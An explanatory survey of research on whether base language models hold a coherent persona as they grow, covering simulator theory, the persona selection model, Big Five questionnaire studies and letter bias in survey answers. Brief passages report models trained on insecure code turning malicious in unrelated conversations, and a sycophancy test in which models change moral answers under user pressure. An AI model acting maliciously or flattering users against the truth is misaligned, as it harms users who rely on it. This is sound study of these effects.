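# How persona coherence in base language models changes with model scale

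## What does it mean for a base model to have a coherent persona?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In the phase called pretraining, developers adjust the parameters of a neural network, often billions of numbers, to make it better at predicting a huge collection of books, web pages, forum threads and code. A base model has learned only to predict text and has had no training to act as an assistant. To generate text with one, a user supplies some opening words, and software repeatedly draws a token from the predicted probabilities and adds it to the text.

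A base model has no fixed voice. It can continue a physics lecture as a physicist would and a furious product review as a furious customer would. A persona here means the traits, views and manner of speech that a model's text expresses, as if one character had written it. Few researchers have directly tested whether larger base models hold a persona more steadily than small ones, as one might expect. Their results conflict, partly because "coherent" can mean several different things.

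### Training stages and the meanings of scale

Most people only encounter models after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for two open models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Base training had three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion tokens that favoured code, mathematics and question answering, and a final stage on long documents. Post-training then combined supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference tuning (learning to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

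The Olmo team included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. The model released as "base" has therefore already trained on assistant-style text, though only as text to predict. Base models from before the spread of chatbots had far less of this text in their training data. This difference may partly explain why a recent base model sometimes gives helpful, even-tempered answers, and it complicates comparisons between model families.

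"Scale" covers three quantities: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the common approximation C = 6ND, where the factor 6 covers the forward pass that makes a prediction and the backward pass that corrects the parameters. By this formula, the first training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, which used about 5.5 trillion tokens, took roughly 10^24 operations. A model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens would take the same compute but might behave quite differently. The two best-known scaling studies also count N differently. The Chinchilla study includes the embedding layers, which store the vocabulary and can be a large share of the parameters in small models, while Kaplan's leaves them out.

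Training on more tokens cannot always make up for having fewer parameters. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) plots prediction loss on LAMBADA against tokens, parameters and compute for Pythia, a family of models of different sizes built by one recipe. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The small Pythia models levelled off with more training tokens, while the 12-billion-parameter model kept improving. Longer training may therefore improve a large model's personas but not a small one's.

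### Why a predictor has to work out who is writing

Pretraining text comes from a huge number of people who disagree with each other, so a model that averaged over all of them would predict badly. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Grammar and general knowledge about vegetables help little in predicting the rest of the sentence, which depends on what else a person with this rare belief would believe.

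Andreas tested the idea on a miniature encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, including the contradictions between them. Each article has a single author, and the text never states the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than today's transformers, on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. As a collection, the network's own articles contradicted one another. Individually, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the equal thirds of the training data. A linear classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

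Real authors are not three tidy types, but the logic carries over. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the distribution of human text as a mixture:

p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here c is the context (the text so far), u is the utterance that comes next, and z is the speaker's state, such as their beliefs, goals and emotions, which is never labeled in the training data. The factor p(z|c) is the probability of each kind of speaker given the context, and p(u|c,z) is the probability that such a speaker would produce u in that context. The integral averages the predictions for all possible speakers, weighted by how probable each speaker is. One can also sample from the formula by first drawing a speaker from p(z|c) and then drawing an utterance from p(u|c,z).

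Pretraining pushes a model towards this distribution because it minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what came next. This amounts to minimising the divergence between the model's distribution and that of the training text. The network need not contain a separate part for each factor, since it could match the left-hand side of the formula without computing the right-hand side in any recognisable form. Andreas's classifier is evidence that, in the toy case at least, the network did contain something like z.

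*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves a closely related identity, with a sum over hidden concepts in place of the integral over speakers. The proof requires sufficient training data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and effective optimisation. Scale matters here because a small network or a short training run may fall well short of those conditions. The proof also assumes that, once the hidden concept is known, the earlier text gives no further information about the next token. This assumption describes ordinary prose poorly, and the version with speakers avoids it by keeping c in both factors.

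### Two authors, worked through

Suppose a corpus contains two equally common types of author, bold and cautious, who answer a series of questions. Each type answers in character 90% of the time. A model that has learned this exactly gives a bold first answer with probability 0.5. If the first answer is bold, then by Bayes' rule the author is the bold type with probability 0.9, so the next answer is bold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

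A weaker model might underestimate the difference between the two types, giving each only a 60% chance of answering in character. After one bold answer, the probability that the next is bold is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, barely more than half.

| | 90/10 difference | 60/40 difference |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer matches, after one answer | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Next answer matches, after two answers that agree | 0.89 | 0.54 |
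| Next answer is in character, once the author's type is certain | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| First answers of two separate fresh samples agree | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As the bottom row shows, if a researcher starts each model twice from the same neutral prompt, the two first answers agree half the time for both models, so this test of coherence does not distinguish the sharp model from the blurred one. Their training loss does differ. On text by the real authors, both models have a loss of 1 bit on the first answer, but on the second the sharp model's loss averages about 0.68 bits and the blurred model's about 0.96. Training therefore favours the sharper distinction, though only at points in a text where the author's type makes a difference.

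Disagreement between two fresh samples need not be an error, because the model may have drawn a different author for each. Kang and colleagues make this point about prompts that list a few demographic traits. Such a list fits a vast number of people, so if two runs express conflicting further traits, the experimenter has in effect sampled two subgroups of those people. The paper's remedy is to add each new trait to the context before the next question, or to use a long life story that narrows the description to roughly one person.

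Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same thing in a game of twenty questions. A user asks a dialogue system to think of an object and then asks questions about it. The system generates answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without settling on an object at the start. If the user asks for the object at the end and then regenerates the reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the previous answers.

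This excuse does not cover every inconsistency between continuations. If a character has already said she is forty, continuations that give her age as forty and as nineteen cannot both be right. But a model should not be expected to be perfectly consistent, even within a single text. The exact model of the two authors contradicts its first answer in 18% of cases, because the authors themselves do.

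### Three kinds of coherence

Within-text coherence means that a character stays the same throughout a single text or conversation. In the two-author example, it is the 0.82 or 0.52 figure. It depends on how distinct the authors are in p(u|c,z) and on whether the model keeps using evidence about the author that may be thousands of words back.

Prompted coherence means that a persona set by the prompt shows up in the same way across different questions and tasks. A prompt that introduces a retired naval officer should affect answers about money and childcare as well as those about ships. The prompt partly narrows p(z|c), and the test is whether that narrowing carries over to subjects the prompt never mentions. How much agreement to expect depends on how much the prompt specifies about the persona, since retired naval officers, for example, differ a good deal on childcare.

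Default coherence means that the same traits or views appear across contexts without being prompted. The mixture formula gives little reason to expect this from a base model. Andreas goes further and argues that, because the training data includes authors with incompatible beliefs, one should not expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. On this view, beliefs belong only to the individual authors that it models in context.

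A base model can still score well on default coherence without having a coherent character. If 95% of the authors in the example were bold, two fresh samples would agree about 76% of the time. A model that had no information about authors and produced bold answers at their overall rate of 86% would get the same score. A steady default may therefore reflect only a lopsided training corpus, or a habit such as always picking the first option.

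Developers use post-training to give an assistant one recognisable voice. According to Kang and colleagues, post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of c. A chatbot's consistency across conversations is therefore poor evidence about its base model.

### Traits that a model represents but does not express

All three kinds of coherence concern the text a model produces. A trait may also be present in the network's internal activations without affecting the text much. Andreas therefore separates two claims, that models infer partial representations of an author's beliefs and goals, and that these representations then influence what the models write. Both claims held in the toy encyclopedia. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Both also held in an earlier experiment that Andreas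 describes, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the sentiment of generated reviews.

A model's answers may not reflect what it represents internally. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on the truth of statements with and without negation. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, identified true statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. Several base models nevertheless failed to use this information in their answers, which post-training corrected. But on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training on average made the answers less sensitive to the difference. Laubrock studied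 truth and authorship rather than character traits, so the result bears on personas only by analogy. It does suggest that a base model may have a stable internal representation even when its answers are muddled.

Some evidence concerns personas and emotions more directly. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still affect the post-trained model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests a recipe that aims to build a desired persona into a model from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinarily pretrained model, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23).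 Most of the gap between the recipes appeared only after post-training, so a behavioural test of the two base models would have missed it.

### The idea that models simulate characters

In 2022, Andreas described language models as models of agents, able to imitate particular authors without being any one of them. Shanahan and colleagues adopted the terms "simulator" and "simulacra", which were already in use online. The simulator is the base model plus the procedure for sampling text from it, and the simulacra are the characters that appear in the text. In their account, the simulator maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence narrows it. They compare this to improvised theatre, where actors don't learn their parts in advance. They also deny that a base model has an authentic voice of its own behind the roles.

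Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the idea its current form. They work at the AI company Anthropic, claim no originality for the idea and cite the earlier writers. The formal statement of the persona selection model has four parts:

- Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas.
- Post-training updates that distribution, with each training example serving as evidence about the character of the "Assistant", the figure that answers the user.
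- The outcome is still a distribution, so context and chance continue to affect which Assistant appears in a given conversation.
- The character of the Assistant is a key determinant of how the finished product behaves.

The persona selection model explicitly does not claim that a chatbot has a single, coherent persona that is consistent across contexts, although readers often interpret it that way. It also does not claim that a model always stays in character or that its simulation is accurate.

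One of their experiments bears on default coherence. They wrote a user's message that proposed one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and had a model continue the message from the point where the coin lands. One task was among those that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, most prefers, and the other was among its least preferred. In the example they print, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. That fits the view that post-training creates a default that the base model lacks. But the researchers chose the tasks based on the post-trained model's preferences, so the experiment could not have detected different preferences in the base model, if it had any.

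### What the view predicts for larger base models

Marks and colleagues leave the question of scale open. They hope for work on how the persona selection model "depends on model scale and training", but they specifically ask what happens to post-trained models as the amount of reinforcement learning grows, rather than what happens to base models as they get larger. Any prediction about base model size is an inference from their general account.

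The inference from better prediction to greater coherence is fairly direct for within-text and prompted coherence. If a larger or longer-trained base model predicts human text better, some of the improvement should come from distinguishing authors more sharply and recognizing more quickly which one is writing. In the worked example, this moves the model from the 60/40 column towards the 90/10 column. Marks and colleagues offer some indirect support in their discussion of assistants that contradict themselves. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then, in the same reply, that it was correct. They attribute such lapses to the underlying model, whose limited capabilities keep it from portraying a believable character. If they are right, more capable models should contradict themselves less often.

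The picture predicts no rise in default coherence. A larger base model could vary as much as a small one from one fresh sample to the next, or more if it has learned a wider range of authors. Its characters should not be any wiser or more honest either. Andreas cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, larger models answered falsely more often than small ones. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories pushed it below 20%. A model that imitates a population better also imitates its mistakes and inconsistency better, so within-text coherence should level off near the human rate, below 100%. The picture does not predict how fast within-text coherence should rise, or whether there is some model size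 below which characters do not hold at all.

People disagree about how much weight these predictions deserve. In the LessWrong discussion of the persona selection model, one commenter objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite of most of their evidence just as well. A central piece of that evidence is that models trained to write insecure code become malicious in unrelated conversations, supposedly because malicious people write such code. The commenter argued that if the models had stayed benign, supporters would have pointed out that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. One of the post's authors replied that the code in question looked deliberately harmful, and added a case where the opposite result would be harder to explain, in which a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century. The commenter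 conceded that this case was a stretch to explain away, but maintained that surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

The objection has some force here, because a supporter of the idea can attribute any break in character to limited capability. Comparing models of different sizes offers a way to test the idea. If the larger models in a suite predicted text better but kept their characters no more consistent within a text, that would count against the idea.

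## Do base models answer personality questionnaires consistently, and does size help?

Psychologists often measure personality with a questionnaire. A person rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and a researcher averages the ratings for each trait. Most questionnaires given to language models cover the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model can answer the same questionnaire thousands of times, so questionnaires may be an easy way to test whether larger base models hold a persona more steadily.

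In the most thorough study so far, base models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters answered personality questionnaires with almost no consistency, and the largest did no better than the smallest. However, the test's design makes it hard for a base model to show a coherent persona even if it can produce one, which weakens the result.

### Early tests

Early studies mainly measured what personality a model had. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, gave a 50-statement Big Five questionnaire to models including GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA. The models replied in free text, and a separate classifier converted the replies into trait scores. The researchers focused on base models because, they argued, developers can train an instruction-tuned model to express any personality.

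*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and attributes this to unfiltered training text. It also cites a 2022 study of BERT and GPT-2 by Caron and Srivastava as evidence that prompts easily change a model's measured personality.

A trait score of this kind doesn't show whether the underlying answers are consistent. A model that alternates between 1 and 5 gets the same average as one that always answers 3. To distinguish them, researchers have to examine how answers to different statements vary together.

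### Reliability and convergent validity

The usual measure of whether the items of a scale vary together is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₓ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i across respondents, and σₓ² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If answers to the items rise and fall together, the variance of the totals is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the answers are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0. If the answers tend to cancel out, alpha is negative.

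Suppose an extraversion scale has two items, "is talkative" and "is reserved". The second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates low extraversion, so the researcher scores it as 6 minus the rating. The table shows four respondents' scores on "talkative" and three possible sets of scores on "reserved", after reversal.

| | Talkative | Reserved, if consistent | Reserved, if unrelated | Reserved, if respondents favour certain numbers |
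|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Respondent 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Respondent 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Respondent 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of totals | | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Alpha | | 0.89 | 0 | −8 |

In the last column, each respondent gave similar ratings to two statements with opposite meanings. Respondent 4, for example, rated "talkative" 5 and "reserved" 4. The answers follow a clear pattern, but it does not reflect extraversion.

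Alpha also rises with the length of the scale, so a long scale can detect even a very weak trait. With 60 items, an average correlation of only 0.03 between items gives an alpha of about 0.65, and an average correlation of 0.35 gives 0.97.

Convergent validity is the degree to which two tests of the same trait give matching scores, and researchers measure it with an ordinary correlation. The consistent respondents in the table average 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5. If they scored 2, 1, 4 and 5 on another extraversion test, the correlation would be 0.95. If they instead scored 3.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.1, it would be 0, because scores on the second test hardly varied and not because they contradicted the first.

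### Eighteen models and 1,250 prompts

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues applied these standards to 18 models, six of them base models, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They revised the paper in 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Their main test was the IPIP-NEO, which has 60 items for each Big Five trait. The second was the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). They added 11 short scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity, bringing the total to 419 items.

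Alpha and correlations require many respondents, and each model is only one. The researchers therefore combined 50 short biographies, five introductory phrases and five wordings of the rating scale into 1,250 "response profiles", and treated each profile as a respondent. A typical prompt contained an instruction to respond in line with a description, a biography (one person likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter), one statement and a request for a rating. No prompt included the model's earlier answers.

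For Google's PaLM models, the researchers took the response option with the highest probability as the answer. They couldn't easily get the options' probabilities for the other models, so they used software that restricts a model's output to the permitted options.

| Model | Parameters | Alpha across the five IPIP-NEO scales | Average correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | | | |
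| PaLM | 62 billion | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.00 to 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 |
| **Post-trained** | | | |
| Flan-PaLM | 8 billion | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Flan-PaLM | 62 billion | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 7 billion | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 |
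| Llama 2-Chat | 13 billion | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 |

Llama 2 offers the only clean comparison of base models by size, and a tenfold increase in parameters made no difference. The other two base models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, had correlations of 0.03 and 0.04. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 12.9 billion of its parameters for each token. The researchers tested PaLM as a base model at only one size, so the study doesn't show whether a 540-billion-parameter base model would have done better.

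Size helped after instruction tuning, but the gains shrank at larger sizes. Flan-PaLM improved a lot from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters and only a little more at 540 billion. Llama 2-Chat gained nothing from 13 billion to 70 billion, although the paper reports the 70-billion model's score inconsistently, as 0.82 in its summary table and 0.80 in its detailed table and text. Instruction tuning mattered more than size. The smallest Flan-PaLM far outscored a base PaLM nearly eight times as large.

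PaLM 62B was the one partial exception among the base models. In humans, agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, and PaLM 62B's scores showed this relation well. The researchers found that, within the PaLM family, size mattered more than instruction tuning for this trait. The base Llama 2 models and Mixtral failed the same check. PaLM 62B's openness and creativity scores, however, were negatively correlated, while in humans the correlation is positive.

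### The test favours models that follow instructions

Serapio-García and colleagues worded their prompts as instructions, with phrases such as "please rate how accurately this describes you". Instruction tuning trains a model to answer such requests, but for a base model the most likely continuation of a rating question may be a line break or the next question on the form. The scoring method could hide this, because it picks the most likely of the five digits even when the model gives them very little probability in total. That choice may then depend on trivial features of the prompt.

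Using a fresh prompt for every statement also puts a base model at a disadvantage. A short biography fits thousands of people, so the model's answers to 60 separate prompts may in effect describe 60 different people. The researchers had good reasons for this design, since it prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones and avoids very long prompts, which models handle less well.

Even a perfect simulator of human text could get an alpha of zero if the biographies revealed nothing about extraversion, because a profile that gave a high answer on one extraversion item would be no more likely to give a high answer on the next. The test measures prompted coherence with a weak prompt. It does not measure within-text coherence, because each text contains only one answer.

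This defence is only partly convincing, because some of the biographies reveal something about personality. One person is "usually very shy", another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out, and a third likes to blame other people. With 60 items per trait, even a slight effect of such details should noticeably raise alpha. An average correlation of 0.05 between items would give an alpha of 0.76, yet no Llama 2 base model exceeded 0.07. So these models made almost no use of the biographies when they rated the statements. It is still unclear whether they couldn't use them or didn't treat the prompt as a questionnaire to fill in.

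### Scores that hardly vary

A correlation near zero can also occur when scores barely vary, as in the example with scores of 3.0 and 3.1. PaLM 62B shows signs of this. For each BFI trait, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its scores were identical, so at least half of the 1,250 profiles had exactly the same score, with no variation among them to correlate with the other test.

The same problem can affect a capable post-trained model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave the BFI to 11 models, either with personas in the prompt or with a grid of parameter settings. With the grid, GPT-4o mini had an alpha of about 0 on every trait, because its answers to each item barely changed. In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, which used biographies, the same model had alphas of 0.90 to 0.95 on the IPIP-NEO. The tests differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable,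 but a model can have an alpha of zero because it gives the same answers every time, which most people would call consistent, as well as because it contradicts itself.

Missing variation does not fully explain PaLM 62B's results, however. Its scores on *different* traits correlated at 0.29 on average (ignoring sign), compared with 0.05 for matching traits. This means its scores did vary across at least some profiles, but the variation did not follow the boundaries between traits.

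### Preferences for certain numbers

One likely cause is response bias, a tendency to favour some answers whatever the statement says. The habit of choosing option "A" regardless of content is another form of it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate bias from personality with a simple model of an answer:

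x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is their bias and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait shifts ratings on the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while bias shifts both in the same direction. Across respondents, the covariance between the average rating on ordinary items and the average on reverse-keyed items is therefore the variance of b minus the variance of θ. A positive correlation between the two averages means that bias varies more across respondents than the trait does.

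Across the Big Five, these correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in nearly 21,000 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in 56 instruction-tuned models. The researchers estimated that bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Among 46 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the bias shrank only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

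Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, but their analysis may explain why PaLM 62B's alphas range from −0.55 for conscientiousness to 0.67 for agreeableness. Suppose a model's answers reflect only a preference for high or low numbers that changes from prompt to prompt. On a scale with 30 ordinary and 30 reverse-keyed items, the preference cancels out of the total, and with some noise in the answers alpha is negative. With 36 items of one kind and 24 of the other, it cancels only partly, and pure bias gives an alpha of 0.59. Between 40% and 60% of the items on each IPIP-NEO scale are reverse-keyed, so bias alone could produce alphas close to PaLM's. The 0.67 is therefore poor evidence of a partly coherent character. The relation between agreeableness and aggression could have a similar cause, depending on how the items in the two scales are keyed.

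Another statistic in the study, Guttman's lambda-6, supports the same conclusion. It reflects how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, whatever the direction of the relation. For PaLM 62B, it was between 0.92 and 0.99, so the answers were highly predictable from one another even where alpha was negative. For the base Llama 2 models, it was at most 0.12. Random answers would give about 0.05, because a regression with 59 predictors and 1,250 profiles explains a little of the variance by chance.

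The base models seem to have failed in different ways. PaLM 62B's answers had a strong pattern that did not correspond to the traits, while Llama 2's were close to random at every size. The different scoring methods may have contributed to this difference. Neither set of answers looks like it came from a character with contradictory traits.

The findings on bias probably don't undermine the high scores of the post-trained models. On scales with nearly balanced keying, bias can't produce alphas of 0.95, so Flan-PaLM's answers must have followed the meaning of the statements. Meyer and colleagues compared different models without giving them personas, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues compared different biographies within one model. Instruction-tuned models may differ from each other mainly in bias and still adjust their answers sensibly to a description in the prompt.

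### Base models compared with their tuned versions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested newer and smaller base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, and the instruction-tuned version of each. It used the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of a goal. Every model answered each item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is).

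Their prompt for base models suited the task better. It still began with instructions, but it ended with "My rating is", which a number would naturally follow.

Post-training made the answers more stable, with a statistically significant drop in variability for self-regulation and for every Big Five trait except agreeableness. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting numbers. The drops in the text are 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, but a figure caption gives 60–66% across traits and names the statistic as the median absolute deviation. The researchers may have mixed two measures of spread, since a 40% drop in standard deviation equals a 64% drop in variance, but this would not explain the self-regulation number.

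This drop is unsurprising because repeated runs from a nearly empty prompt measure default coherence. PaLM 62B's scores may have looked more uniform because Serapio-García and colleagues always took the most likely answer, which removes the variation between samples that Han and colleagues measured.

Han and colleagues also looked at whether the traits fitted together as they do in people. They used the Big Five scores to predict self-regulation, with these results:

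| Trait | Expected relation, from human studies | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Agreeableness | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Openness | Positive | Not significant | Positive |
| Neuroticism | Negative | Not significant | Negative |
| Extraversion | Mixed | Not significant | Positive |

The base models showed two of the four clear relations found in humans. This is the best questionnaire evidence that small base models have any human-like trait structure, and it goes against the near-zero results for Llama 2. The evidence is still weak, because the analysis pooled six models and a relation could reflect differences between them without existing within any one model. A model that favours high numbers could also score high on several scales at once.

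Because the results are pooled, the study also provides little evidence about the effect of size. The researchers did not report whether the 8-billion-parameter base model was steadier than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and they tested no base models above 8 billion, so they would have missed a change that appears only in larger models.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A consistent questionnaire profile matters more if it predicts how a model behaves in other tasks. Han and colleagues tested whether it does in 12 tuned models, some much larger than those in the first comparison. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would lose it points and end the game. To test sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The remaining measures covered stereotyping and two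 aspects of honesty.

The questionnaire scores predicted this behaviour poorly. About 24% of the relations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its relations in the expected direction. Prompting the models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found much the same across 11 models. With personas in the prompt, average alphas were between 0.79 and 0.86, about as high as in people, but Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07.

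Serapio-García and colleagues got a far more favourable result when they asked four post-trained models to write social media posts. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.67 on average with the personality a text-analysis tool detected in the posts, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The result was probably better because each prompt described the person's traits outright, for example as "extremely" talkative or silent. The model could use these words both to fill in the questionnaire and to set the tone of a post, whereas choosing how many cards to turn over requires a less direct inference from the description.

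Neither research team gave base models the behavioural tasks, so they left open the most important possibility here, that a base model might answer questionnaires badly but still write a consistent character in a story or conversation.

### Newer questionnaire tests

In the more recent *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) estimate traits from a model's internal activations instead of a handful of self-ratings, which they argue shift too much with small changes in wording.

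*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests base models with TRAIT, a set of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and the Dark Triad, and takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer. It repeats the questions in six formats, which gives some protection against quirks of a single prompt. However, the study compares models trained on different data. Giving the same questions to a suite of models that differ in size would show more directly whether scale helps.

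## Do base models keep the same viewpoint when a question is reordered, reworded or varied?

Researchers can test consistency directly with opinion surveys by asking the same question in several forms. Someone with a settled view should give the same answer when the options are reordered or the question is reworded, and the opposite answer when the question's meaning is reversed.

Small base models often fail the easiest of these tests because they choose an option by its letter. Base models with tens of billions of parameters do this much less, but several results suggest that their answers reflect a weak lean, close to 50/50, rather than a firm viewpoint. The two largest studies report findings that seem contradictory but can both be right. One describes base models' answers as close to uniformly random, and the other finds base models more consistent than post-trained ones. A model that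 is undecided on every question can still be very consistent, because it stays undecided when the question is varied.

### Choosing by letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, 2023) asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models had 110 million to 175 billion parameters, and the base models included GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3. Each prompt contained one question, on a topic such as a person's sex, health insurance or income, followed by lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers took the model's probability for each option's letter as the next token and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

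They measured how spread out the answers were with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Here k is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 if it gives every option the same probability. H is not very sensitive near 1, so a model with a mild preference can still score close to 1. For example, a 60/40 split between two options has a normalised entropy of 0.97.

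The entropy of the answers should have varied widely between questions. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, but most answer "no" when the survey asks if they have given birth in the past 12 months. Yet each base model's answers had similar entropy on nearly every question, and this entropy rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's parameter count. Taken at face value, this would mean that larger models express a wider range of people.

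The real cause was A-bias, the tendency to choose the option labelled "A" whatever it says. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define it as

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the probability of choosing the letter A, averaged over all the ways of assigning the answers to the letters. A model that ignores the letters has an A-bias of 0. With two options, a model that always chooses A has an A-bias of 0.5. Every model showed substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. Post-training made little difference to its strength.

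The researchers suspected that small models favour "A" because so many English sentences begin with that word. When they relabelled option B as "I", an even more common first word, the small models switched to favouring "I". Using letters with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, weakened letter bias somewhat, but models of all sizes became more likely to favour options by their position in the list. In the standard format, position bias faded more with size than letter bias, which remained common even in the larger models.

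### Averaging over answer orders

Survey researchers control for order effects by shuffling the options between respondents. To do the equivalent with models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented each question with its answers in every possible order, up to a limit for questions with many options, and averaged each answer's probability across the orders. In this average, which they call the adjusted response, a preference for the letter A helps every answer equally.

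The table illustrates this with a yes/no question and three imaginary models. The question's content triples the odds of "yes" in all three, but the effect of the letter A differs between them.

| Effect of the letter A | P(yes) when "yes" is option A | P(yes) when "yes" is option B | Adjusted P(yes) | A-bias | Normalised entropy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.81 |
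| Triples the odds | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Multiplies the odds by 50 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

After adjustment, the answers of base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question. Entropy no longer rose with model size, so the earlier rise had reflected weakening A-bias and not a broader range of opinions.

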